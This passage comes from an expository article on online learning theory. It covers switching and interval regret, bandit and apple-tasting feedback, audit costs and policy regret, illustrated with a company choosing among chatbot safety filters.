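
$$R_T(S)\le\frac1\eta\left[\ln N+S\ln\frac N\alpha+(T-1-S)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\right]+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

4. Nobody has to store all those weights. In any round, the learner only needs the total weight of the sequences that use A at that moment, the total for those that use B, and so on. After the round, the whole group using A shrinks by the same factor, $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss of A}}$. A fraction 1 − α of its weight then stays with A, and the rest spreads equally over all N policies. That is exactly the Fixed Share update, so four numbers do the work of the entire list.

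In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) prove the same bound differently, by tracking the learner's probabilities from round to round. They also show that another repair, keeping every probability above a minimum, gives essentially the same guarantee.

The best settings are α = S/(T − 1) and $\eta=\sqrt{8C/T}$, where C stands for the expression in square brackets. The bound is then $\sqrt{TC/2}$, and it simplifies to

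$$R_T(S)\le\sqrt{\frac T2\left[(S+1)\ln N+S\ln\frac{e(T-1)}{S}\right]}.$$

The first term in the brackets arises because the learner doesn't know which policy is best in each of the S + 1 stretches, and the second because it doesn't know when the changes happen. With four filters and few changes, the second term is much larger. For ten changes, the two terms are about 15 and 79.

### How many changes a learner can follow

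This table gives the tuned bound for four policies and 10,000 rounds.

| Changes | Share α | Learning rate η | Regret at most | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 83 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 255 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 687 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1,871 | 0.187 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.93 | 4,816 | 0.482 |

A single change triples the regret bound to 255, which is still small compared with 10,000 decisions. With 1,000 changes, the bound allows the learner to lose almost half a point more per decision, on average, than the comparator. With more than about 3,500 changes, the bound exceeds 7,500. A learner that ignored the data and kept all four probabilities at 0.25 could lose at most 7,500 points more than any sequence of policies.

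A longer run lowers the bound on average regret only if changes become rarer. If the number of changes stays at ten, the regret per decision tends to zero as T grows. But if the best filter changes once in every 100 requests, S and the bound on total regret both grow in proportion to T, so the bound per decision is 0.187 whether the run lasts 10,000 requests or a million.

No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose again that a separate fair coin toss decides each policy's loss in each round, so any learner loses half the rounds on average. Divide the run into blocks of 100 rounds and let the comparator use the luckiest of the four policies in each block. Within a block, a policy's total loss has a standard deviation of 5, and the luckiest of four averages about 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, so the learner's regret is about 5.1 per block, or 0.05 per decision, however long the run lasts.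 A comparator that can switch policies every round loses only when all four tosses go badly, which happens in one round in 16 on average. Over 10,000 rounds, it loses an average of 625 and the learner an average of 5,000.

The coin example forces a regret of only about 515 with 99 changes, while the guarantee is nearly 1,900. Part of this gap comes from the fixed blocks, because a comparator that could also choose when to change would do better than the one in the example. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) states that the order of the Fixed Share bound cannot be improved in general. So if attackers can overturn the ranking of the safety filters every few dozen requests, no rule for choosing among those filters has a useful guarantee against the best sequence. The operator then needs a filter that works against both kinds of request.

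### Choosing the share in advance

Fixed Share needs α and η before the run starts, which requires guessing the number of changes. Once both are set, the bound on regret against a sequence with S changes grows linearly with S. It is about 385 + 30S with the settings for ten changes, and about 151 + 104S with the settings for one change. The settings for one change therefore give a much lower bound if nothing changes (about 151 instead of 385), but a much higher one if there are ten changes (about 1,190 instead of 687).

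Koolen and de Rooij name two drawbacks of the algorithm. A badly chosen share causes a penalty that grows linearly with time, and the regret depends on the length of the run even when the number of changes is bounded. They consider logarithmic loss, which scores probability forecasts, and propose lowering the share over time or learning it from the data.

Another remedy is to run 14 copies of Fixed Share, tuned for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 changes, and use Hedge to choose among them as if they were policies. By the standard bound, this adds at most $\sqrt{T\ln 14/2}$, or about 115, to the regret of the best copy. If there are ten changes, the copy tuned for eight is close to ideal. Not knowing the number of changes therefore adds much less regret than the changes themselves do.

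Knowing how the policies are related can also lower the bound. If the best policy can change to any of 100 thresholds, each change adds ln 100, about 4.6, to C. But the best threshold is more likely to move from 0.50 to 0.51 than to 0.90. Koolen and de Rooij describe starting weights for ordered policies that favour jumps between nearby ones. If every change went to one of the two neighbouring thresholds, it would add only ln 2, about 0.7, though a jump across the scale would then add more.

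### Guarantees on every stretch

A switching bound limits the total regret over a whole run, but not how that regret is distributed over time. A company might have a regret of 687 over 10,000 requests, with most of it in a single week. Interval regret is static regret counted over one stretch of rounds, against the best policy for that stretch. In the example, Hedge's interval regret over the second half is 4,979, although its static regret for the whole run is 21.

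Fixed Share limits interval regret as well. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, its regret on every stretch of at most τ rounds is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\ln(eN\tau)}.$$

This bounds regret at about 46 over any stretch of up to 500 rounds. But the learner's settings depend on τ. A learner tuned for 500 rounds reacts so strongly to recent losses that its regret bound against the best single policy over all 10,000 rounds is about 521, compared with 83 for Hedge. The bound of 46 is also useless for a stretch of 40 rounds, because regret over 40 rounds can't exceed 40.

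A learner that is good at every length at once needs a different construction. The older measure, adaptive regret, takes the worst value over all stretches whatever their length. It cannot in general be smaller than order $\sqrt T$, which is no help for stretches shorter than about 100 rounds in a run of 10,000. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, therefore ask for more. They call an algorithm strongly adaptive if its regret on each stretch is nearly as small as that of the best algorithm designed for that stretch alone, up to factors logarithmic in T. Their method works with any ordinary algorithm, such as Hedge:

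1. For every power of two, divide time into consecutive blocks of that length. Blocks of length 1,024, for example, begin at rounds 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 and so on.
2. At the start of each block, launch a new copy of Hedge that knows nothing of the past, and discard it when the block ends. At round 10,000, 14 copies are running, one for each length from 1 to 8,192.
3. Give the copy for a block I of length |I| a starting weight $\eta_I$, equal to $1/\sqrt{|I|}$ or to one half if that is smaller. After each round, multiply its weight by $1+\eta_I r$, where r is the learner's loss minus the copy's loss.
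4. Before each round, pick a copy with probability proportional to its weight and use the policy that it recommends.

After the change at round 5,000, the old copies still favour A, but new copies keep starting. One of length 1,024 starts at round 5,120. After 11 rounds, it gives B more than half its probability. It then loses less than the learner, so its weight grows.

The proof first bounds the regret on each of these blocks, where it has two parts: the copy's own regret and the learner's regret relative to the copy. It then covers any other stretch with blocks whose lengths rise and then fall. Rounds 5,001 to 10,000, for instance, split into 13 blocks, growing from length 1 to 2,048 and shrinking back to 1. Because the lengths at least halve towards both ends, the square roots of the lengths add up to no more than a constant times the square root of the whole stretch. With Hedge as the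 base, the regret on a stretch of τ rounds that ends at round s is of order

$$\left(\sqrt{\ln N}+\log s\right)\sqrt{\tau}.$$

Nobody has to specify τ or the number of changes, and the computing time per round grows only by a factor of order log t.

The constants in the published bound are large, though. Its term $40\log(s+1)\sqrt\tau$ exceeds 10,000 for a run of 10,000 rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing at that horizon. The sharper inequalities inside the proof limit the regret over the second half of the example to about 2,160. That is better than Hedge's 4,979, but Fixed Share tuned for stretches of 5,000 rounds guarantees at most 165. The theorem shows that one algorithm can handle all lengths, but at the scale of the example, an operator with even a rough idea of the relevant length would do better with Fixed Share. The construction also needs to see every policy's loss, and no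 algorithm achieves comparable interval guarantees when it sees only the loss of the policy it used.

Interval bounds add up to a switching bound. A sequence with S changes consists of S + 1 stretches, with one policy in each. If the learner's regret on every stretch of τ rounds is at most $c\sqrt\tau$, then its regret against the sequence is at most the sum of these amounts, which is largest when all stretches have equal length:

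$$R_T(S)\le c\sum_{k=1}^{S+1}\sqrt{\tau_k}\le c\sqrt{(S+1)\,T}.$$

The reverse does not hold, because an algorithm with a good switching bound can still do badly over a short period. For safety, performance over short periods may matter more than total regret, because good results during the rest of the year don't help the users affected by a bad week.

### Gradual drift

Counting changes is a crude measure when the environment drifts. If the ideal mixture of filters shifts from only filter A to only filter B in 5,000 tiny steps, it changes 5,000 times but moves no further in total than it would in one abrupt switch.

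The total variation distance between two mixtures is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. A complete switch from A to B has distance 1, and moving a tenth of the probability has distance 0.1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the comparator be a different mixture of policies in every round and add up the distances between consecutive mixtures to get a total m. With a finer analysis of the same algorithm, they prove that the Fixed Share bound holds with m in place of S. For the slow move from A to B, m is 1, so the guarantee is 255, the same as for one sudden change.

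Path length applies the same idea to a learner that sets a number or a vector directly. Let $u_t$ be the comparator's setting in round t. Its path length is the sum of the distances between successive settings,

$$P_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert.$$

A threshold that drifts from 0.9 down to 0.3 has a path length of 0.6, however many steps it takes. The basic algorithm is online gradient descent, which after each round moves the setting a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes to Martin Zinkevich (2003) the result that its regret is of order $(1+P_T)/\eta+\eta T$, where $P_T$ is the path length and η is the step size. With the best step size, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, and no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. As with Fixed Share,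 the best step size depends on the amount of change, which is unknown, and adding a second level that chooses among several guesses again solves the problem.

These results require convex losses, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two settings is never more than the average of the losses at those settings. The right-or-wrong loss of a filter threshold is not convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as the threshold passes a request's score. A company tuning its threshold this way would have to use a convex loss instead, and the guarantee would apply only to that loss.

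Some losses are curved, and curvature makes drift easier to follow. Common examples are squared error and logistic loss, the standard loss for training a classifier that outputs probabilities. They have a property called mixability. Given any distribution over possible predictions, there is one prediction whose loss, whatever the outcome, is at most

$$-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}.$$

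The proof for Hedge uses Hoeffding's lemma to show that the expected loss exceeds this same quantity by at most $\eta/8$ in each round. With a mixable loss, the learner makes the single prediction, so the extra term disappears.

Zhang and colleagues use this in a continuous version of Fixed Share. The learner keeps a probability distribution over all values of a d-dimensional parameter, reweights it by exponential weights after each round, and mixes in a fixed bell-shaped distribution with a share of 1/T. For such losses they prove a regret of order

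$$d\,\log T\left(1+T^{1/3}P_T^{2/3}\right).$$

With a path length of 1 and 10,000 rounds, $T^{1/3}$ is about 22, whereas $\sqrt T$ is 100. Constants and logarithmic factors can cancel much of that advantage when T is moderate, but the advantage grows with T. An earlier bound by Baby and Wang has the same dependence on T and $P_T$, but a factor of $d^{10/3}$ instead of d. For ten parameters, that factor is about 2,154 instead of 10. The new algorithm doesn't need to know the path length, but its predictions may lie outside the class of models it competes with, and its computation per round grows with the number of rounds. A lower bound for squared loss has a factor of $d^{1/3}$, so the dependence on the dimension might still be improved.

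None of this speeds up the choice among four finished filters, because the expected loss of a random choice is a weighted average of their losses, which has no curvature. This could help with the classifier behind them if the company continually updates the risk score using logistic loss.

One can also measure how much the losses themselves change, instead of the comparator. Lu and Zhang take the largest change in any policy's loss from one round to the next, square it, and add up the squares to a total V. Their algorithm starts from the guess that the next losses will equal the last ones, and it never lets a probability fall below a small floor. Its switching regret is of order

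$$\sqrt{(S+1)\,V\ln\frac{NT}{S+1}}+S+1.$$

In the example, the losses change only twice, once at the start (which counts as a change from zero losses) and once at round 5,001, so V = 2. With the learning rate set for that value, the explicit bound is about 15, compared with 255 for Fixed Share. Ordinary traffic is less regular. A harmless request often follows a harmful one, so a filter's loss jumps between 0 and 1 even when the mix of requests stays the same. V could then be as large as 10,000, which raises the bound for one change to about 890. V is a better measure of change when each round's loss is a day's average.

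### Learning when and where to restart

Fixed Share returns the same fraction of weight after every round and spreads it evenly. Both habits are wasteful if a change leaves traces in the recent losses, and Hu's framework lets them vary. After round t, the learner may choose how much weight to return, $\rho_t$, and how to divide it, $q_t$, using anything it has seen so far. In the bound with a constant learning rate, a change to policy j then contributes

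$$\ln\frac1{\rho_t}+\ln\frac1{q_t(j)},$$

where Fixed Share has ln(1/α) + ln N. The guarantee holds for any rule that picks these numbers, though a rule that sends weight to the wrong policies makes it weaker.

With four filters, a perfect forecast of which one will be best next helps little. It saves ln 4 (about 1.4) per change, which lowers the guarantee for ten changes from 687 to about 634. Knowing when a change is coming would save more. With a thousand policies, knowing which one will be best next matters too, because it saves ln 1,000 (about 6.9) per change.

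Hu trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to make these choices. It takes the recent losses of every policy as input and outputs the learning rate, how much to return and how to divide it. During training it learned to imitate the best switching sequence, computed afterwards by the method described above. At test time it received only past losses. This design allows the learning rate to vary. If it does, the theorem bounds a weighted regret, in which rounds with a higher rate count for more, and no longer bounds ordinary switching regret.

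The main test used seven families of artificial data, each with 20 sequences of 600 rounds and 32 policies. The table gives the average switching regret for Hedge, Fixed Share, a variable-share method with hand-written rules, and the transformer.

| Family | Hedge | Fixed Share | Hand-written rules | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 25.70 | 19.58 | 19.38 | 18.93 |
| Drift | 23.71 | 19.59 | 19.09 | 18.64 |
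| Hetero | 28.95 | 21.36 | 21.16 | 20.73 |
| HeavyTail | 27.04 | 21.82 | 21.69 | 21.17 |
| Mix | 23.09 | 19.55 | 19.52 | 19.39 |
| Predictive | 21.04 | 16.86 | 16.63 | 16.14 |
| Adversarial | 31.31 | 21.39 | 21.19 | 20.64 |

The transformer has the lowest average regret in every family. It beat Fixed Share on all 20 sequences in six of the seven families, and on 80 per cent of them in the Mix family. Its regret is only about 1 to 5 per cent lower than Fixed Share's, whereas Fixed Share's is 15 to 32 per cent lower than Hedge's, so most of the benefit comes from returning any weight at all.

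The transformer's lead over Fixed Share grew with the number of policies, as the formula suggests it should, from about 2 per cent with 64 policies to 4 per cent with 256 and 6 per cent with 1,024. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because Hu measured them against the sequence that had generated the data. Finding the best sequence for so many policies would have taken too much computation.

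The one test on real data used a household's electricity consumption, sampled every ten minutes. Hu kept the last 20,000 readings and split them 70 to 30 by time. The policies were simple forecasting methods, such as moving averages and linear regression. The differences in regret were larger this time. Against the best sequence with ten changes, the regret per round was 0.0193 for Hedge, 0.0186 for Fixed Share, 0.0099 for the hand-written rules and 0.0080 for the transformer. Fixed Share hardly improved on Hedge, while the hand-written rules achieved most of the transformer's improvement over Hedge without a neural network.

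Hu also reports that the ranking is the same with 5 and 20 changes, but this is weak evidence for Hu's claim that the ranking doesn't depend on a lucky choice of that number. Allowing more changes lowers the comparator's loss by the same amount for every method, and the gaps between the methods are the same in all three cases to within rounding. The three results therefore amount to one comparison, and each electricity figure comes from a single run.

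Hu reports the experiments in a single-author preprint and does not state how many changes the comparator was allowed in the main artificial test. The results suggest that a learned rule can improve somewhat on Fixed Share when changes follow patterns it has met in training. An attacker who changes tactics on purpose may not follow such patterns. Hu also cautions that such benchmarks do not establish how the method performs in deployment, where the learner's actions may affect later data.

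## When only the chosen policy's outcome is seen

Hedge, Fixed Share and the strongly adaptive algorithm all need the loss of every policy after every round. Safety decisions often don't provide this, because when a system refuses a request, no one learns whether answering it would have done harm. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two other examples. Users often don't check the emails that a spam filter removes, and a court that keeps someone in prison for fear of a new crime never learns whether that person would have committed one.

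What the learner can find out falls into three cases:

- Every policy's loss. With reviewers' labels, the company can score all four filters on the same log, so it has full feedback and the earlier bounds apply.
- Only the loss of the policy used. Suppose each round is a whole conversation, which gets a single score at the end. A stricter filter would have sent the conversation in another direction, so the log can't show what score it would have received. This is bandit feedback.
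- The truth, but only about requests that the system lets through. An allowed request turns out harmful or harmless, which settles the loss of all four filters. A refused request reveals nothing, not even the loss of the filter that refused it. The literature calls this apple tasting.

Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, describe all such cases with one kind of diagram. Each action is a point, and an arrow from one action to another means that taking the first reveals the loss of the second. The smallest achievable regret in an oblivious environment grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$, depending on the arrows. Bandit feedback and apple tasting both allow $\sqrt T$, so learning remains possible, but the constants and the dependence on N differ a good deal.

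### Estimating the losses that nobody saw

The standard algorithm for bandit feedback is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, state it for rewards. A simplified version for losses works like this:

1. Compute the probabilities $p_{i,t}$ with Hedge's formula, using estimated total losses in place of the true ones.
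2. Draw one policy, apply it and observe its loss.
3. Divide that loss by the probability of having drawn the policy. This is its estimated loss for the round, $\tilde\ell_{i,t}=\ell_{i,t}/p_{i,t}$. Every other policy gets an estimate of zero.
4. Add the estimates to the totals.

If the strict filter has a probability of 0.1 and would lose 1, its estimate is 10 when the learner uses it and 0 when it doesn't. The average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, the true loss. The probability cancels in the same way for any policy:

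$$\mathbb E\,\tilde\ell_{i,t}=p_{i,t}\cdot\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}}+(1-p_{i,t})\cdot0=\ell_{i,t}.$$

The estimates are therefore unbiased but noisy. The average squared estimate is $\ell_{i,t}^2/p_{i,t}$, which is 10 for the strict filter, although the true loss never exceeds 1.

This noise changes the proof for Hedge at step 3. Hoeffding's lemma needs a known range, and the estimates can be very large. The inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for every $x\ge0$, takes its place. The extra term in each round is then $\eta^2/2$ times the average squared estimate under the learner's own probabilities, and the expected value of that average is

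$$\sum_{i=1}^N p_{i,t}\cdot\frac{\ell_{i,t}^2}{p_{i,t}}=\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_{i,t}^2\le N.$$

A rarely used policy has a very noisy estimate, but it also carries little weight, and the two effects cancel. What remains is one unit of noise for each policy on the list. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives

$$\mathbb E\,R_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta NT}{2}=\sqrt{2TN\ln N}\quad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{NT}}.$$

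For four filters and 10,000 rounds, this is about 333, compared with 83 for Hedge. The cruder inequality accounts for a factor of 2 in that fourfold increase, since it would give 167 even with full feedback. The missing losses account for the other factor, $\sqrt N=2$. Auer and colleagues' original bound is $2\sqrt{e-1}\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, or about 617. Their version also draws a policy at random in a small share of the rounds, 1.8 per cent here, so that the learner never stops trying any of them.

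Long lists suffer most. Listing 100 thresholds instead of four raised Hedge's bound only from 83 to 152, but it raises the simplified Exp3 bound from 333 to about 3,035, which is 0.3 per decision. No cleverer algorithm avoids this growth, because Auer and colleagues prove that some loss distribution forces an expected regret of at least $\sqrt{NT}/20$. (That is only 10 in the running example, so it establishes how regret scales and says little about its size.)

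Comparing policies incurs less regret when they often agree. If 100 policies all choose among three actions, such as answering, refusing and asking a human, the observed outcome of one action gives information about every policy that recommended it. Exp4, a variant of Exp3 for this case, has a regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$, where K is the number of actions. Replacing N with K inside the noise term of the calculation above lowers the result from 3,035 to about 526.

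All of these bounds concern expected regret, and actual regret can vary more around that expectation here than it did for Hedge. Auer and colleagues warn that Exp3's regret varies so much that it might reach the order of $T^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds. They propose a modification, Exp3.P, that favours rarely used policies when their estimates are uncertain. In the example, its regret bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 4,270, compared with 206 for Hedge. That bound is too weak to be useful at this horizon.

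### Full and partial feedback in a real system

In *Not-a-Bandit*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on a problem of speed rather than safety. In speculative decoding, a small model called a drafter guesses the next few tokens (words or pieces of words) that a large language model would write. The large model checks all the guesses at once and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Output is faster when more tokens are accepted, and the choice of drafter does not change the distribution of the text.

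For each of three large models, the researchers trained seven drafters, each specialised in a field such as Python, chemistry or news articles. Earlier work had treated the choice among drafters as a bandit problem, because only one drafts at a time. But once the large model has produced the final text, every other drafter can compute the probability that its own drafts would have been accepted. On the Llama model, this takes about 2.5 milliseconds per drafter, compared with 76 for one pass of the large model. The researchers' method, HedgeSpec, uses these probabilities with a version of Hedge that has no learning rate.

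The table gives the mean number of accepted tokens over seven test sets, with tokens per second in brackets. EAGLE is a single general-purpose drafter, and EXP3Spec and UCBSpec are bandit methods that choose among the specialists.

| Large model | EAGLE | EXP3Spec | UCBSpec | HedgeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.69 (74.3) | 4.86 (65.2) | 5.09 (68.9) | 7.15 (90.4) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.23 (47.5) | 4.37 (49.8) | 4.58 (52.7) | 6.37 (69.4) |
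| Qwen-3-32B | 2.88 (20.8) | 4.33 (31.6) | 4.50 (33.2) | 6.21 (40.4) |

An operator who knew the right specialist for every Llama test set would have averaged 7.43 accepted tokens. HedgeSpec averaged 0.28 fewer and EXP3Spec 2.57 fewer. With Llama, both bandit methods did worse than EAGLE, so having seven specialists to choose from hurt performance. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's short answers, which end before a bandit learner has found the right drafter. The Qwen models write longer answers, and with them the bandit methods beat EAGLE. Adding drafters hurt the bandit methods and barely affected HedgeSpec, as one would expect from the factor $\sqrt N$.

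The experiment also included a fixed classifier that sent each request to a drafter and made no errors on its test data. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompts to give two answers and choose the better one, the classifier misrouted 98 per cent of the medical questions and 90 per cent of the mathematical ones. HedgeSpec still outperformed EAGLE.

The methods differ in their update rules as well as in their feedback, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Scoring an unused drafter is also unusually easy, whereas scoring an unused safety filter may require somebody to judge an answer that the system never gave.

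### When the best policy changes

Exp3.S combines Exp3 with the weight-sharing step of Fixed Share. If the learner knows a limit S on the number of changes, its switching regret is of order $\sqrt{SNT\ln(NT)}$. If the learner doesn't know such a limit, Auer and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to S instead of $\sqrt{S}$.

Repeating the Fixed Share derivation with estimated losses gives an explicit bound of $\sqrt{2NTC}$, where C is the same expression as before. With four filters, this is four times the full-feedback bound, or about 1,020 for one change, 2,750 for ten and 7,490 for a hundred. The last figure barely improves on the 7,500 guaranteed by keeping all four probabilities equal.

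These bounds cover the whole run. For short stretches the situation is worse, because Daniely and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can have a good guarantee on every stretch. However small the positive number ε, no algorithm keeps its regret on all stretches of τ rounds to order $\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$, even with extra factors logarithmic in T. Their proof needs only two policies, here an ordinary filter and a strict one:

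1. In every round, the ordinary filter loses 0.5 and the strict one loses 1. Each use of the strict filter adds 0.5 to the regret. If the learner's expected regret over T rounds is at most k, it uses the strict filter at most 2k times on average.
2. Divide the run into 4k equal stretches. In at least one of them, the learner's average number of uses of the strict filter is no more than one half. The chance that it never uses the strict filter there is therefore at least 50 per cent.
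3. Now change the losses in that stretch alone, so that the strict filter loses nothing. Until the learner tries the strict filter there, everything it sees is the same as before, so it behaves as before. With a probability of at least one half, it loses 0.5 in every round of the stretch while the strict filter would have lost nothing.

The expected regret on that stretch is at least a quarter of its length. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner with a total regret of 25 has a blind stretch of 100 rounds, and one with a total regret of 10 has a blind stretch of 250. To keep total regret low, the learner must avoid choosing inferior policies, so one of them can improve without the learner noticing. As T grows, the blind stretches of a learner with sublinear regret get longer, which rules out the general guarantee.

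Exp3's random trials help only a little. In the original version with four filters, a filter that has fallen far behind still has about a 0.45 per cent chance of being chosen in each round. If an attack makes it the best choice for 100 rounds, there is about a 64 per cent chance that the learner never uses it in that time. Even if the learner uses it and incurs no loss, its weight grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, which makes little difference if the leading filter's weight is a million times larger.

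An emergency safety rule, such as a strict mode that refuses most requests, scores badly in ordinary weeks, so a bandit learner rarely chooses it. When a coordinated attack makes it the best policy for an hour, the learner has no evidence of the change. Regret over the whole year could still be low despite this failure. The operator should give such a rule its own trigger, or score it in the background on requests that another policy handles, if the log contains enough information to do so.

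### Letting a request through to learn the truth

In apple tasting, by contrast, the learner doesn't see the mistakes it makes by rejecting things. David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long introduced the problem, and *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to their example of a packaging plant, where a learner judges apples by their looks and finds out whether one is rotten only by tasting it. For a filter, tasting means letting a request through. If an attack succeeds and the company notices the harm, it learns at once which filters would have stopped the attack. But if all filters refuse a kind of request that has become harmless, the log contains no evidence of the mistake, and it can go on indefinitely.

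If one of the four filters is always right, the learner can allow a request whenever any filter with no known mistakes would allow it. If the request proves harmful, the learner discards every filter that would have allowed it. The perfect filter is never discarded, so the learner never refuses a harmless request. Each harmful request it allows eliminates at least one of the other three filters, so it makes at most three mistakes, compared with two under full feedback.

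Raman and colleagues show that larger classes of rules can be much harder to learn, even when one rule in the class is perfect. Depending on the class, the worst-case expected number of mistakes is bounded by a constant, of order $\sqrt T$, or of order $T$. With full feedback, only the constant and $T$ are possible. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many kinds of request is harmless. With full feedback, one mistake is enough to identify it. A learner that sees nothing after a refusal has to keep accepting some requests to find the harmless kind, and its mistakes grow as $\sqrt T$.

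When no filter is perfect, Raman and colleagues' algorithm EXP4.AT adds up the weights of the filters that would allow the request and lets it through with roughly that probability. If it does, the truth gives a loss for every filter, and the algorithm divides each loss by the probability of having let the request through. With losses of 0 or 1, its regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{T\ln N},$$

or about 353 for four filters and 644 for 100. The factor $\sqrt N$ is gone because one allowed request scores the whole list.

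To keep its estimates unbiased, EXP4.AT must sometimes allow a request that every filter would refuse. In the four-filter example, it does so with a probability of 0.8 per cent. If all 10,000 requests were harmful and every filter refused them, EXP4.AT would still allow about 83, only to observe their outcomes. The bound counts each as a loss of 1, which is hard to defend when the filters guard against serious harm.

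The random choice is not always necessary. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, prove that if a class contains a perfect rule and a randomised learner can find it while making a number of mistakes that grows more slowly than the number of cases $T$, a deterministic learner can too. The deterministic learner's mistake bound is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, which is unavoidable for some classes. Choosing the order of the cases, as a company with a backlog could, also helps in some classes. But Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, find that when no rule in the class is perfect, regret still grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt T$.

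### What audits cost

Often, the company can learn the missing losses without allowing anything dangerous. Reviewers can pick a past decision at random, read the request and work out what each filter would have lost. Feng and Loh restate a bound for a learner that audits m of its T decisions on average and learns from nothing else:

$$\mathbb E\,R_T\le T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

| Audits in 10,000 decisions | 4 policies | 100 policies |
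|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 167 | 303 |
| 2,500 | 333 | 607 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 960 |
| 100 | 1,665 | 3,035 |

With four filters, 2,500 audits give the same bound as the simplified Exp3. With 100 policies, 100 audits are enough. In general, scoring all N policies in one round out of N gives the same bound as seeing one policy's loss in every round, so a company with many policies should put its effort into audits. The audits have to be random, though, because reviewing only the refusals that users complain about leaves out users who gave up without complaining.

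Audits add more to the regret if each one uses up a round. Suppose the company can learn the losses only by taking a special action that may itself lose 1. Then m audits can add as much as m to the regret. In the four-filter example, the bound is smallest at about 411 audits, where it is about 1,230. The regret now grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

Audits also limit how long a change can stay hidden. If reviewers check 1 per cent of decisions, an attack that lasts 50 requests has a 61 per cent chance of escaping every audit. If they check 10 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. For a safety filter, the shortest attack the operator needs to notice is therefore a better guide to the audit rate than total regret.

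## When the environment reacts to the policy in force

Audits and reviewers' labels show what each filter would have done with the requests that arrived, but not which requests would have arrived under another filter. Static regret compares all filters on the same requests, so it ignores any effect a filter has on which requests arrive.

To state this exactly, let $X_t$ be the policy that the learner uses in round t, and let its loss $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ depend on all choices so far. Static regret is then

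$$\max_i\ \mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},i)\big].$$

The comparator i takes the learner's place for one round at a time. It meets the consequences of the learner's past choices, and its own choices have no consequences. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari therefore define policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* as

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(i,\dots,i).$$

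Now the comparator is in force from the first round, and the environment reacts to it. In an oblivious environment the two definitions agree.

Static regret and policy regret can differ by almost the total number of rounds. Suppose that after any round in which the permissive filter is in force, the next request is an attack that gets past all four filters. All other requests are harmless, and all four filters allow them. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always uses the permissive filter loses 1 in every round after the first, for a total of 9,999. The other three filters would also have lost 9,999 on the recorded requests, so the static regret is zero. But if any of them had been in force throughout, it would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is 9,999. Arora, Dekel and Tewari warn that a learner can achieve low static regret in this way, by making the policies it is compared with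 perform badly too.

### An early choice with permanent consequences

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every reactive environment. The proof in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* needs only an environment in which the first choice fixes all later losses:

1. The learner draws its first policy from some distribution. Take any policy y that has a positive probability p of being drawn.
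2. In round 1, every policy loses 0. From round 2 on, every policy loses 1 if the first choice was y, and 0 if it was not.
3. The learner's expected total loss is p(T − 1), whatever it does after round 1.
4. Any fixed policy other than y would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T.
5. The static regret is zero, because in every round all policies have the same loss.

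Hedge starts with equal probabilities, so with four filters and 10,000 rounds its policy regret is about 2,500. If the example is reversed, so that only one filter is a safe first choice and the other three lead to a loss of 1 in every later round, the regret is about 7,500. Full feedback doesn't reduce the regret, because the learner sees four equal losses after each round.

A leak can have this effect. Suppose the company launches with the permissive filter. An early user extracts the chatbot's hidden instructions and uses them to write a prompt that beats every filter. Once the prompt is public, attacks succeed whichever filter is in force. Reviewers who score the log will find that all four filters do equally badly, so they would be correct to report zero static regret.

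An environment that reacts gradually can also cause linear regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent who knows that the learner uses Exp3, computes the learner's current probabilities from its past choices, and gives each policy a loss equal to its probability. Attackers who concentrate on the filter they expect to meet behave roughly like this. The learner's expected loss in each round is the sum of the squared probabilities. With four filters, that sum is at least 1/4, so the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 2,500.

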